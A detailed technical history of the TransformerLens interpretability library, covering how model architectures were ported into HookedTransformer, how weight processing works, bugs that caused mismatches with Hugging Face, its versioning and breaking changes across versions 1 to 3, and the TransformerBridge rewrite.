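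TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 91%* (2024), a copy of the configuration code from that November, lists 66 settings. Many describe a model's size, such as its number of layers. Others each exist because of one model family. One makes the two halves of a layer run in parallel instead of one after the other, which a comment describes as "a weird cursed thing done by GPT-J". Three were used only for Google's Gemma 2. Another works around a bug in Nanda's code for some of his own models.

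The exceptions also appear outside the settings. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* reproduces part of the main class, including an extra step after the logits that only Gemma 2 needed and a special case for any tokenizer with "gemma" in its name. Every other model runs through the same code, so a mistake in a change for one family could affect the rest.

### From Hugging Face to HookedTransformer

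A contributor started with the model's configuration file on Hugging Face and translated its entries. TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Analysis Guide*, which dates from version 3 but uses the same names, maps `hidden_size` to `d_model` and `num_attention_heads` to `n_heads`. Contributors entered some of these numbers by hand and sometimes got them wrong. For example, the change that added the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models includes a correction to the dimensions of the 7-billion-parameter version.

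The next step was to convert the weights. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo2.py* (2026) shows a complete conversion for OLMo 2 in under 60 lines. For each layer, the code splits the query matrix, which covers all the heads, into one matrix per head. In a model with 16 heads of width 128 and a residual stream of width 2,048, one 2,048-by-2,048 matrix becomes 16 matrices of 2,048 by 128. The code does the same for the keys and values. OLMo 2 has no biases, which are constants that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights, so the code sets HookedTransformer's biases to zero.

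Most of this is routine, but two lines in the file depend on where the model applies normalisation. OLMo 2 normalises the output of each attention layer, whereas GPT-2 normalises the input. The conversion stores OLMo 2's normalisation weights under `ln1`, the name HookedTransformer uses for the step before attention in other models. Contributors therefore had to change the order of operations as well as copy the weights. The history in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a mirror of the repository, shows that they corrected the order after writing a first version and also had to add a normalisation step for queries and keys.

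#### Features that GPT-2 lacks

Rotary position encoding is one of the features that needed new code. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. A rotary model leaves the stream alone and instead treats each query and key as a series of pairs of numbers. It rotates pair *i* by

position × B^(−2i/d),

where *d* is the number of values it rotates and *B* is a constant, 10,000 by default in HookedTransformer. The first pair turns quickly as the position increases and the last very slowly. When the model compares a query with a key, only the distance between the two tokens affects the angle. Models differ in the constant, in how many values they rotate and in which values they pair up, and HookedTransformer has a setting for each.

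Grouped attention caused a different problem. In GPT-2 every head has its own queries, keys and values, but in many newer models several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo3.py* shows how a conversion handles this, by cutting the key matrix into fewer pieces than the query matrix. But researchers had tools built for one set per head. An option that gives each head a separate copy of its input did not work properly with grouped attention until a contributor, wesg52, fixed it in version 1.16.0. Version 2.6.0 added a way to ungroup the heads, so that a researcher can change one head's keys without changing those of other heads.

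In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mistral AI's Mixtral, each layer has several alternative blocks, called experts, where GPT-2 has one. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Supporting these models in TransformerLens required two more settings and a new component.

#### Comparing the logits

Once the converted model ran, the contributor had to run the same text through the Hugging Face version and compare the logits. Meyer found in 2024 that this was one of the two main obstacles for people adding models, and that the other was that many did not know how to begin. He planned tutorials, a rule that every new model must come with a comparison, and a small tool to produce it. About half a year later, version 2.8.1 included a notebook for comparing models. In the autumn of 2024, a user was still asking for a guide to adding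 models.

The automated tests also had gaps. The project tested the smaller models in each family, but the smallest Llama had 7 billion weights, too many for a routine test. Meyer's best idea was to make a tiny untrained Llama and check that it loaded. This would catch crashes and sudden changes, but it could not show how accurate the real model was. In June 2026, the tests still ran only 14% of the OLMo 2 conversion code, not much more than the lines Python executes when it opens the file.

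### Weight processing

By default, HookedTransformer also rewrote the converted weights into a form that is easier to analyse and gives the same predictions. The most important part of this processing concerns layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies whenever it reads from the residual stream.

Layer normalisation first subtracts the mean of the list of numbers and divides by the root mean square of what remains. Call the result *n*. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The next layer multiplies by its weights *W* and adds its bias *b*, so the output is

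(n ⊙ γ + β)W + b,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The division depends on the input and has to happen every time the model runs. But γ and β are fixed after training, so TransformerLens can fold them into the next layer:

W′ = diag(γ)W
b′ = b + βW

Here diag(γ) is a matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so diag(γ)*W* is *W* with each row multiplied by the matching entry of γ. The new output, nW′ + b′, equals the old one.

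Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers, (5, 1). Subtracting their mean, 3, leaves (2, −2), and dividing by the root mean square, 2, gives n = (1, −1). Let γ = (2, 0.5), β = (1, 0), W = (3, 4) and b = 0.

- Without folding, scaling gives (2, −0.5) and shifting gives (3, −0.5). The next layer computes 3 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 7.
- With folding, W′ = (6, 2) and b′ = 3. The next layer receives (1, −1) and computes 6 − 2 + 3 = 7.

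The folded weights show that the first number matters three times as much to this layer as the second. In the original weights, the second number looks slightly more important, because its weight is 4 and the first's is 3, but those weights leave out γ, which quarters the second number relative to the first. In TransformerLens' *further comments*, Nanda argues that it never makes sense to treat γ and *W* as separate objects.

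Folding changes an intermediate activation, even though the logits stay the same. The next layer receives (3, −0.5) before folding and (1, −1) after it, so a hook that records this vector returns different numbers for the same model and text. This is one reason why version 3's switch to unprocessed weights by default could alter existing results.

HookedTransformer made several other changes of this kind. Since *n* always has a mean of zero, subtracting the same amount from every entry of W′ has no effect, so the library centred W′. In the example, (6, 2) becomes (2, −2), and the output is still 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. For the same reason, the library centred the weights that write to the residual stream. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, the constants it adds to its values have the same effect whatever it attends to, so the library moved these constants into a single bias for the layer.

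Centring the last matrix, which produces the logits, shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on differences between logits. Anyone comparing the logits with Hugging Face's has to turn this step off or allow for the shift, or a correct model will look wrong.

New architectures made weight processing harder too. Llama and many later models use a simpler normalisation called RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and has no β. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, γ can still go into the next layer, but the centring after it must be turned off. The contributor collingray added this in version 1.14.0. OLMo 2 is harder to process because it adds the normalised output straight to the residual stream, so there is no next layer for γ to go into.

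### Mismatches with Hugging Face

A rewritten model can load, produce fluent text and still differ from the original. Before version 1.11.0, logits from Llama 2 were wrong by around 1, according to Safety's copy of the release notes. An error of that size in one token's logit but not another's changes their relative odds by a factor of about 2.7. Two contributors, obalcells and andyrdt, reduced the errors to around 0.0001.

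Version 2.8.0 added the settings for two Llama 3.1 models, but their rotary encoding was wrong, and Safety lists the correction in the next release, 2.8.1. The first attempt had the wrong value for the constant *B* and lacked an adjustment that Meta had made for long texts, which slows the most slowly turning pairs by a factor of 8 and leaves the fastest unchanged. The error from the missing adjustment grows with the distance between tokens. If a pair turns by 0.0001 radians per token when it should turn by an eighth of that, the angle between tokens 10 apart is off by less than 0.001 radians, but the angle between tokens 5,000 apart is off by about 0.44. A comparison on one short sentence could easily miss this error.

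A user had asked for the adjustment by name before version 2.8.0 came out. The request is listed in *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* from Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects.

One fault with Bloom, a family of open models unrelated to Joseph Bloom, came from a default setting. HookedTransformer normally puts a special start token before every text, because attention heads often attend to the first position when no other token is relevant, and Nanda found that adding the token tended to give better results. In version 2.9.0 Degen turned this default off for Bloom models. He also fixed a fault that made them produce strange text when they reused stored keys and values from earlier tokens, a standard way to speed up generation. Bloom models of up to 7 billion weights had been available since about January 2024, so these faults may have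 lasted for most of a year. Degen later set the same default again in the models' configuration, which suggests that his first fix was incomplete.

Gemma 2 needed several repairs. Nanda opened the pull request for it around July 2024, within weeks of Google's release. A user soon reported that one version's logits did not match Hugging Face's, and another contributor corrected the number by which the model divides its attention scores. Later that year, according to Ecosyste.ms, someone asked whether the library had the order of Gemma 2's layers wrong. These layers alternate between attending to the whole text and attending only to the most recent part of it. Both kinds behave identically on a text short enough to fit in that recent part, so a wrong order would be another fault that a short test would not reveal. The report was still open in early 2025, and the user may have been mistaken.

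Some of the disagreement came only from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two ways of doing the same multiplication can differ in the last digits. In mid-2024 the contributor joelburget proposed changes to make parts of the library match Hugging Face's GPT-2 exactly. Rounding differences are usually harmless, but in a mixture-of-experts model, if the router scores two experts almost equally, a tiny error can reverse their order and send the token through a different set of weights.

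TransformerLens' *Special Cases* documents this for Mixtral. In half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits, the standard deviation of the absolute error in the logits was about 0.002. That would change the relative odds of two tokens by about 0.2%, too little to affect most experiments, although individual errors can be larger when a token is routed to a different expert. The documentation recommends using higher precision or skipping weight processing. Skipping it probably helps because folding multiplies weights together and rounds the results, which introduces small errors before the model runs.

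These cases suggest that wrong settings were a more serious problem than rounding. They were also harder to find, because each fault appeared only with certain models, long texts or particular options.

### Who added the models

Users did most of the work of adding models. The release notes on Safety for versions 1.12.1 to 1.16.0 list 12 pull requests that added models. They came from 10 people, none of whom was Nanda, Bloom or Meyer.

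| Contributor | Models |
|---|---|
| Aaquib111 | Qwen |
| YuhengHuang42 | CodeLlama 7B |
| SeuperHakkerJa | More Bloom models |
| Felhof | Mistral 7B |
| cmathw | Phi, Gemma |
| andyrdt | Qwen 1.5 |
| collingray | Yi, Mixtral |
| sheikheddy | Llama 2 70B Chat |
| joelburget | Llama 3 |
| coolvision | Compressed Llama |

The username sheikheddy belongs to Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who later supported Meyer's appeal for money. For five of the 10 people, the model was their first contribution to the library.

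In 2024 the maintainers started adding more models themselves. Meyer added Llama 3.2 and later Llama 3.3, and Nanda returned to add Gemma 2. Outside contributors still added Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 4.

This arrangement brought in many models with little work from the maintainers, since people who needed a model for their own research had a good reason to add it. But a model could wait indefinitely if no willing programmer needed it. Contributors also had no obligation to stay, so when somebody later found a fault in a model, a maintainer or another volunteer might have to repair it. In mid-2024, Meyer reported that the Qwen implementation was too inaccurate, months after two other people had written it.

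### How long requests waited

There is no reliable total for how many models people requested, but the issue tracker gives a partial picture. Ecosyste.ms's list of the 100 most recent issues and pull requests, from about October 2024, includes 36 issues, 25 of them still open. Judging by their titles, 6 of the open issues were about adding models and 5 were about suspected inaccuracies in models the library already had. So nearly half of the recent open issues came from the need to rewrite each model.

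A similar list from about February 2025 has 23 issues, 12 of them open. Requests for QwQ and Qwen 2.5, both from Alibaba, had opened and closed within a few months, but one for OLMo was still open. Both lists include only recent items, so they leave out anything that had been waiting longer.

The delay between a model's release and its support varied enormously.

| Model | Model's release | Support in TransformerLens | Approximate delay |
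|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Version 1.16.0 | Weeks |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Version 2.7.0 | Weeks |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Version 2.8.0, corrected in 2.8.1 | 3 months |
| Mixtral | December 2023 | Version 1.16.0 | 4 months |
| OLMoE | September 2024 | Merged around March 2026 | 18 months |

Llama 3 was added quickly because the library could already run Llama 2. Mixtral needed new code for its experts, and Nanda's request for Mixtral support, which he marked "help wanted", had been open for about three months when collingray submitted a pull request. Technical difficulty was not the only cause of delays. Support for Llama 3.1 took longer to arrive than support for the newer Llama 3.2, apparently because nobody had taken on the work.

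OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts version of OLMo, took the longest to add, although joelburget opened a pull request for it within weeks of the model's release. Jonas Rohweder included that work in a larger pull request for the OLMo family around the end of 2024, and others finished it more than a year later. The final change credits at least six people, including Meyer and Larson. Its history contains dozens of small steps. Many fixed formatting, type checks and demonstration notebooks, and several were necessary only because the rest of the library had moved to version 3.

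Some architectures did not fit into HookedTransformer. BERT processes text in both directions, and T5 has one part that processes the input and another that generates the output, so TransformerLens added separate classes for them. It later added a warning for people who tried to load T5 into HookedTransformer. Nanda had opened a request for Google's T5 around the end of 2022, and Bloom opened another for BERT and T5 in 2023. Ecosyste.ms lists both requests as closed by October 2024.

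### Families, architectures and single models

Meyer's and Larson's figures for the library's coverage seem hard to reconcile. Larson says version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families and version 3.0 supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Meyer wrote on Manifund that version 2 supported 200 models and the test version of its successor almost 5,000.

These figures count different things. A model here means one set of trained weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B. An architecture is the code that runs a model, and companies often publish many models that share an architecture. A family usually means a brand name and can include several architectures. For example, Gemma and Gemma 2 have separate code on Hugging Face.

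Counts of supported models can differ even within one paper. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a library that gives Hugging Face models a common interface. The paper gives the library's coverage as 16 architecture families in one place and 21 in another, and its appendix lists 26 model classes.

The number of families or architectures therefore roughly doubled between versions 2.0 and 3.0, while the number of models grew about 45-fold from Meyer's figure of 200. Most of the increase in models comes from a change in how the library recognises them. Version 2 accepted only names on its list. In 2024 a user who tried to load a version of Phi-3 with a longer context got a not-found error, and another asked for support for fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further). Version 3 can try to load any model with a supported architecture, including thousands of fine-tuned ones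 that few researchers will use. The number of architectures is the better measure of the maintainers' workload.

### Was one implementation worth it?

This mainly helped people who wanted to run the same analysis on several models. Dumas, whose own library is an alternative to TransformerLens, acknowledges this advantage. He notes that the layers of GPT-2 and Llama have different names when researchers access the models directly through Hugging Face.

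A separate implementation also gave some protection from changes at Hugging Face. Dumas reports that version 4.54 of its library changed what Llama and Qwen layers return, which caused silent errors in many interpretability experiments. HookedTransformer's hooks did not depend on those return values. Its weight conversions did depend on Hugging Face's names for the weights, but a changed name would normally stop the model from loading, which is much easier to notice than a wrong result.

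However, Dumas says that each architecture takes manual work, that the converted model may differ subtly from the original, and that any optimisations in the original code are lost. The release notes support his first two points. Every user gained from the common interface, but a few volunteers and the maintainer had to convert the models and find the faults.

The design was probably the right choice for GPT-2 and models close to it. It let Nanda and the early contributors build tools that worked across all of them, and each conversion was fairly small. It became harder to justify as new models added rotary encodings, shared keys and experts, and normalised in different places, because contributors had to reimplement each difference in HookedTransformer when somebody had already written the code for Hugging Face.

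In 2024, Meyer warned that this problem would keep growing as more models appeared. He described three possible solutions: a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, plugins that would let people publish support for a model outside the main project, and a more modular configuration that models could share. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the final answer, but the project eventually chose the wrapper.

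## Releasing changes that break users' code

Contributors corrected the rotary encoding of Llama 3.1 in version 2.8.1, so anyone who repeated an earlier experiment on that model could get different results. Maintainers can't avoid such changes entirely, but they can number releases so that users know which updates are safe to install.

Semantic versioning is a common rule for showing which releases may break users' code. A version has three numbers, as in 2.8.1. The maintainer raises the last one (the patch number) after fixing a bug and the middle one (the minor number) after adding a feature. A release may remove or change something users rely on only if it raises the first number (the major number). Code that works on version 2.0 should therefore run on 2.16, but its owner should read the release notes before installing 3.0.

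The rule covers everything in a library that outside code can reach. For TransformerLens, Meyer counted classes, functions and their parameters, the data that functions return, and the keys for looking up that data. This is a broad commitment because every hook name is such a key.

### Renamed keys in version 1

The project did not officially follow semantic versioning before 2.0. Version 1.1.0 included a contributor's change titled "Make project versioning clearer", according to Safety, but the numbering remained inconsistent. Version 1.12.1 added the Qwen models, a new feature, under a patch number. Version 1.14.0 limited Mistral 7B to texts of about 2,000 tokens, five days after 1.13.0 had introduced the model, so an experiment on longer texts could have failed after a minor update.

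The renamed keys Meyer found while repairing the demonstration notebooks were a clearer breach, because a program that looks up an activation under its old name stops with an error. Meyer concluded that a project written for 1.0 might need changes to run on 1.17, and that listing every difference was probably not worth the time.

That was a reasonable decision for a part-time maintainer with two dozen releases to compare. But anyone who wants to run research code from early 2023 now has to find the renamed keys one error at a time or install the version its author used.

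### Version 2.0 and HookedSAETransformer

Meyer published version 2.0.0 on 30 May 2024. He raised the major version number mainly because earlier releases had already broken the rule and he wanted to start over. He promised that code written for 2.0 would run on every later 2.x version.

Version 2.0 did remove one substantial feature, HookedSAETransformer, which let researchers insert sparse autoencoders into a HookedTransformer model. Connor Kissane had contributed it, and it had come out in version 1.17.0 on 30 April, 30 days earlier. In his announcement, Meyer listed it among the achievements of his first month, but also said he had removed it "at the last minute" and directed its users to SAELens, Bloom's library.

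He gives no reason. The new rule may have been part of the reason, since anything still in 2.0 would have had to stay until 3.0, which came almost two years later. Few people can have built much on a month-old feature, but anyone who did got no warning. They could probably have stayed on version 1.19.0, which piwheels lists with the same release date as 2.0.0.

Meyer handled two smaller features more gently. He deprecated `move_model`, an option that controlled whether moving stored activations to another device also moved the model there, and a function called `cache_all`. Both kept working, but users had notice that they were scheduled for removal in 3.0. He also promised to announce new deprecations prominently in the release notes. If he renamed a key, the old name would keep working until the next major version.

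### Fixes that changed results in version 2

Code written for 2.0 could keep running throughout the 2.x series but produce different numbers. Version 2.2.0 changed the accuracy of models across the library, according to Safety. In December 2024, version 2.11.0 stopped adding a start token to texts for Qwen models by default, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. A text of ten tokens, which had produced activations at 11 positions, now produced them at ten. A program that read position 5 would get the next token's activation instead, with no error.

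The same release made the library raise an error when users combined a particular attention option with grouped attention. Some code that used to run would now fail, but its results had presumably been unreliable.

Whether these changes broke Meyer's promise depends on what "data returned" covers. If it means the names and general form of the data, most of the changes were ordinary bug fixes. If it also includes the numbers, nearly every accuracy fix would have needed a new major version, and users would soon have stopped paying attention to major versions. Meyer's practice fits the first reading, which seems right for a library with so many inaccurate models to fix. But someone reproducing a published figure may need the old output, including its mistakes, so it isn't enough for a paper to report only the major version.

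Changes in other software could also force a release. Version 2.9.1 came out three days after 2.9.0 to deal with a change in a package that TransformerLens depended on. According to Safety, version 2.3.0 dropped official support for Python 3.8, although the project's own code may otherwise have kept working on it.

### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, removed `move_model` and `cache_all`, as Meyer had planned. Users had nearly two years' notice. The larger changes affect people who move from `HookedTransformer` to the new loader, `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers`.

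| Change | Effect on old code |
|---|---|
| `move_model` and `cache_all` removed | Code that uses them fails |
| Four loading options missing from the new loader | Code that passes them to it fails |
| Short model names deprecated | They work, with a warning |
| New hook names | Old names work as aliases |
| New loader leaves the weights unprocessed | Code can run and read different activations |

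The four missing options are `n_devices`, which spreads a model over several graphics processors; `move_to_device`, which controls whether the library moves the model to the chosen device; `first_n_layers`, which loads only the first few layers; and `n_ctx`, which sets the maximum length of a text. None of them was on Meyer's list of deprecated features, and `first_n_layers` was added only in version 2.5.0, in September 2024, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*.

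Larson was still working out how the new loader should handle several processors, so he asked anyone who needed these options to open an issue describing what they used them for. By the summer of 2026, contributors had added tests for loading a model across several processors and fixed bugs they found. Until then, people whose models did not fit on one processor had a good reason to stay with the old loader.

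### Different activations without an error

Users who install version 3.0 and keep calling `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` still get processed weights. The risk arises when they follow the project's advice and switch to the new loader.

```python
# Version 2
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")

# Version 3, with the old weight processing
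from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

Without the last line, the model has Hugging Face's original weights. It makes the same predictions, so a user who only looks at the generated text won't notice the difference. Attention patterns also stay the same apart from rounding. But the residual stream is no longer centred, the logits may all be shifted by the same amount, and the learned scale γ of each normalisation step is no longer part of the next layer's weights.

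The last of these can reverse the result of direct logit attribution, a method for estimating how much one part of a model raises one token's score relative to another's. In the name-completion task, a researcher would divide an attention head's output by the final normalisation's scale, then multiply it by the difference between the output weights for "John" and "Mary". Suppose the head's output is (1, −1), the difference in the original weights is (1, 2), and γ is (3, 0.5).

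- With processed weights, the difference already includes γ and becomes (3, 1). The result is 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 2, which is the head's real effect on the gap between the two logits.
- With the original weights, the same code leaves γ out and computes 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.

The head favours "John", but the second result makes it appear to favour "Mary". TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists this method first among those that need the old processing. The list also includes measurements of the residual stream's size.

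The call that restores it changes the weights in place, so a user who wants the original weights back has to reload the model. The documentation advises against calling it twice, which repeats some of the processing. With `no_processing=True`, the call provides the old hook names but leaves the weights unchanged, which helps a developer find out whether a wrong number comes from the model or from the processing.

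The documentation is inconsistent about the old hook names. In version 3, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, the residual stream entering the first layer, becomes `blocks.0.hook_in`. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, both names return the same activation on a newly loaded model, so old code would run without compatibility mode and return unprocessed activations. But the page on compatibility mode describes the old names as existing only after the call that enables it. In that case, forgetting the call would often protect the user by raising an error immediately.

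Even after the call, some hooks differ between architectures. Hooks at the input to attention normally read the residual stream before normalisation, as in HookedTransformer, but on OLMo 2 and BERT-style models they read it after attention, because these models normalise in a different place.

Leaving the weights unchanged by default makes sense for new users, who can compare their logits directly with Hugging Face's, but it is riskier for people porting existing research. Larson explained the change in his announcement, and the migration guide and README cover it, but people who don't read these may miss it. Version 3 contains both loaders, so users can run the same text through each and compare the activations their analysis needs.

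### Branches and release notes

The project still uses the separate development branch that Meyer created, and under the current rules in TransformerLens' *Contributing*, only maintainers may send changes directly to the main branch. The new core was developed on a third branch, so Meyer could keep publishing 2.x versions without including unfinished version 3 code.

The project has no file where contributors record how their changes affect users. A maintainer writes the release notes at the end from pull request descriptions and the commit history. The guide asks contributors to point out breaking changes, but if a contributor does not realise a change is breaking, the maintainer has to spot it among dozens of others. The early 1.x releases show how easy it is to miss a renamed key.

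### Tests, and the ones that do not run

In 2024, Meyer separated the project's unit tests, which check one piece of code, from its integration tests, which check several together. The project still keeps them separate and also has acceptance tests. According to TransformerLens' *Tests*, unit tests rarely load a model, integration tests load one or two small ones, and acceptance tests run full models and check the results from start to finish.

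TransformerLens has switched off the acceptance tests for its old core, although these are the tests that most closely resemble what a researcher does. *Test Quarantines*, an inventory of every test the project skips, lists three whole files of them, covering HookedTransformer and the separate classes for BERT and T5. The stated reason is test pollution, in which one test leaves something behind that affects a later one. Nobody had found the cause when the inventory was written in 2026, and the contributing guide describes changes to HookedTransformer as "essentially untested" at this level.

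The unit and integration tests for the old core still run. According to the project's reports, tests executed 77% of the code in its main file in April 2025 and 66% in mid-2026. The quarantine probably accounts for part of the drop, though the file also changed between the two dates.

This can still harm users of HookedTransformer, even though it is in maintenance mode and receives few new features. Contributors who change something that exists in both cores must update both in the same pull request, a rule the project adopted because differences between the two had repeatedly caused bugs. The old core therefore still changes, and its users have the most existing research to protect.

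Some of the skipped tests concern the move to version 3. They include checks that activation patching gives the same results on both cores, and checks for gaps in the old hook names on particular architectures. These tests would help show whether a ported experiment still works.

Skipped tests are also easy to overlook because they do not count as failures. In *Fixed SVD interpreter test*, has9800 (2026) repaired several tests that had been skipping because the models they loaded did not always meet the tests' requirements. Larson merged the change the day has9800 proposed it.

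The checks for new models also missed faults in compatibility mode. In the summer of 2026, developers found that turning the mode on caused a crash with GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. With StarCoder2, a model for writing code, it shifted the log probabilities by 0.032, which changes the probabilities by about 3%. According to the repository's history, both models had passed the standard verification because the developers ran it without the comparison to HookedTransformer, the only step that turns on compatibility mode. The developers fixed both faults and added tests for them.

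TransformerLens 3 requires Hugging Face Transformers 5.4.0 or later and sets no upper limit, so users can run it with releases that did not exist when it was tested. Any minor Hugging Face release can break the new core's support for a model, according to *AGENTS.md*, TransformerLens' instructions for AI coding agents that contribute to the project. Hugging Face used to publish minor releases every five weeks but began to publish them weekly with version 5, according to its release notes on NewReleases' *pypi transformers 5.0.0*. Two people with the same version of TransformerLens can therefore be using different versions of Hugging Face Transformers, and the TransformerLens version number does not show which one.

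### How often each maintainer published

Piwheels lists 52 releases up to June 2025. Bloom's start date is uncertain, so the table counts his period from version 1.6.1, whose README names him as maintainer.

| Maintainer | Period | Releases listed | Per month |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nanda, possibly with Bloom towards the end | 25 December 2022 to 9 September 2023 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Bloom | 10 September 2023 to 31 March 2024 | 13 | 1.9 |
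| Meyer | 1 April 2024 to 19 June 2025 | 29 | 2.0 |

Meyer's figure is probably a little low. The list omits several version numbers, including 2.12.0 and 2.15.1, which both appear in the project's release notes. It also omits 1.18, 2.15.2 and 2.15.3, some of which may never have come out.

Bloom and Meyer published releases at almost the same rate, even though Bloom was doing research and Meyer had a grant for maintenance. Bloom's releases were less regular. He published three in 12 days in January 2024, then none for two months until version 1.15.0 on 28 March, days before Meyer took over.

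The number of releases is a crude measure of work, because ten of Meyer's 29 releases were patches, and a patch can be a single line. He described version 2.10.0, in December 2024, as probably the last big update before 3.0, but at least six more minor versions followed.

Version 3.0 came out ten months after 2.16.1, the last version on the piwheels list. That day, Depscope counted 62 versions, ten more than piwheels. One of the ten is 3.0 itself, and others may be test versions or fill gaps in the older list, so at most nine other releases came out in those ten months. Meyer's earlier rate would have produced about 20. The slowdown came while Meyer, Degen and later Larson were replacing the library's core, which was some of the heaviest work in the project's history.

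Depscope listed 3.1.0 by 30 April 2026, so Larson published it within two weeks of 3.0. He had told users to expect frequent small releases as they reported bugs. Development continued through the summer, and the number of architecture families given in the README rose from more than 50 in mid-year to more than 140 by about early September. Further 3.x releases have probably followed, but 3.1.0 is the last with a clear public date.

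### What version 4 may remove

Larson intends to remove the old core, HookedTransformer, in version 4. In his April announcement, he listed the removal among his goals for the following year and promised to keep users informed if the decision became official. The contributing guide already describes the removal as settled. Version 4 had not come out by September, since that month's README still listed HookedTransformer as a deprecated option.

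The short model names are due to be removed at the same time. Larson is also considering removing the aliases for old hook names, because they take work to maintain. Somebody who ports a project now but keeps the old names might have to edit it again for version 4, so he recommends the new names for new code.

Larson has not said whether `enable_compatibility_mode` will stay. Removing it would disrupt users more than removing the aliases, since they can find and replace old names in their code. Users whose analyses depend on processed weights would have to rewrite their calculations or stay on version 3.

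## Replacing the core with TransformerBridge

The replacement for HookedTransformer began as one of the three ideas Meyer listed in 2024, a general wrapper around Hugging Face models. The other two were plugins and a configuration system that models could share. Meyer wrote then that many people had strong opinions on the question and that finding the best solution would probably take several roundtable discussions. Nobody seems to have published a record of any such discussions. By July 2025 he had a working proof of concept of the wrapper, called TransformerBridge.

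A wrapper runs Hugging Face's own code, so it leaves much less to rewrite than the other proposals. Plugins would have let people publish support for a model without waiting for a maintainer, and shared configuration would have let them reuse more code, but somebody would still have had to rewrite each model and get its logits to match. Version 3 also adopted the plugin idea. According to TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration*, anyone can now publish support for an architecture in a separate package, which works as soon as a user installs it.

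### From proof of concept to release

In his appeal on Manifund, Meyer planned to spend two months getting the new core to a beta version and then to help people switch. He would release it as version 3.0 after testing all reasonable uses of the library. He also wanted it to load models not on Hugging Face, so that companies could study their private models by writing a single configuration file.

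In a later update, Meyer reported that the first beta was out and a second would follow the next day. He does not say when the first one appeared, so it is unclear whether he met the two-month target. He also made his condition for the official release stricter by requiring version 3.0 to cover "absolutely all use cases" of version 2.

Hugging Face was changing its own library while the team was still finishing the bridge. InfoQ (2025) reported in December that Hugging Face had redesigned weight loading for version 5 of Transformers. Around March 2026, contributors including Daniel Dale adapted TransformerLens to the new version, according to the TransformerLens repository's history. Version 5 kept one of the rotary settings in a different place, returned expert router scores in a new shape and converted tokens back into text differently, though each of these changes was small.

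Larson released version 3.0 in April 2026. It did not meet Meyer's condition, because the new loader lacked four of the old options. He asked users to report as a bug anything that had worked in version 2 but failed in version 3. Releasing it then was probably better than delaying it, because HookedTransformer was still in the package for anyone who needed the missing options, and people who wanted to study newer models had already waited a long time.

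### How the bridge works

A user calls `boot_transformers` with a model's Hugging Face name. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes what happens next:

1. TransformerLens reads the model's configuration file, which names its architecture (`LlamaForCausalLM`, for example), and selects the adapter for that architecture.
2. Hugging Face Transformers loads the model with its original code and weights.
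3. TransformerLens translates the model's settings into its own names, such as `d_model` for the width of the residual stream.
4. It puts a wrapper around each part of the model that the adapter lists, such as an attention layer or a normalisation step.
5. It registers hooks on each wrapper, including `hook_in` where data enters and `hook_out` where data leaves.

When the model runs, a wrapper passes its input to any function the user has attached to `hook_in`. Hugging Face's code then computes the output, and the wrapper passes that to any function attached to `hook_out` before the model continues. Hugging Face models use different names for the MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. In TransformerBridge, a researcher can read the first layer's MLP output as `blocks.0.mlp.hook_out` in any of these models.

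Some models need extra steps. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values with one matrix, so in GPT-2 Small, Hugging Face's code produces one list of 2,304 numbers for each token. The bridge splits this into three lists of 768, divides each into 12 heads of 64 numbers, and adds hooks to the pieces. A researcher can still silence the values of one head, as in the experiment on GPT-2 Small.

Running Hugging Face's code also gives researchers less control. HookedTransformer could start partway through a model from a residual stream that the researcher supplied. TransformerBridge can stop early but has to start from the first layer, because Hugging Face's code runs the loop over the layers, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* explains. A researcher can get the same result by overwriting the residual stream with a hook, but the earlier layers still have to run.

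Attention is the main part of the model that the bridge changes. The fastest ways of computing attention never store the full attention pattern, which researchers often want to see. In TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, an adapter switches the Hugging Face model to a slower method, called "eager", that stores the pattern. For many architectures, the bridge also recomputes attention with its own code so that users can change the scores and patterns while attention is being computed.

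That code can contain the same kind of mistake as the old core. Llama's rotary encoding pairs each number in the first half of a query with one in the second half, while Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 pairs neighbouring numbers. The bridge applied Llama's pairing to ERNIE, which shifted its logits by up to 13.6. A shift of that size in one logit changes a token's odds relative to another's by a factor of about 800,000. The developers found the error while adding ERNIE and fixed it. For models with more unusual attention, such as Llama 4, they leave the whole attention calculation to Hugging Face's code, which is safer but usually gives researchers access to fewer intermediate steps.

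### Writing an adapter

An adapter is a Python file that specifies where the bridge can find each part of an architecture. The TransformerLens contributing page calls writing one "mostly bookkeeping". The project's *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* explains the process, using a Llama-style model as the main example.

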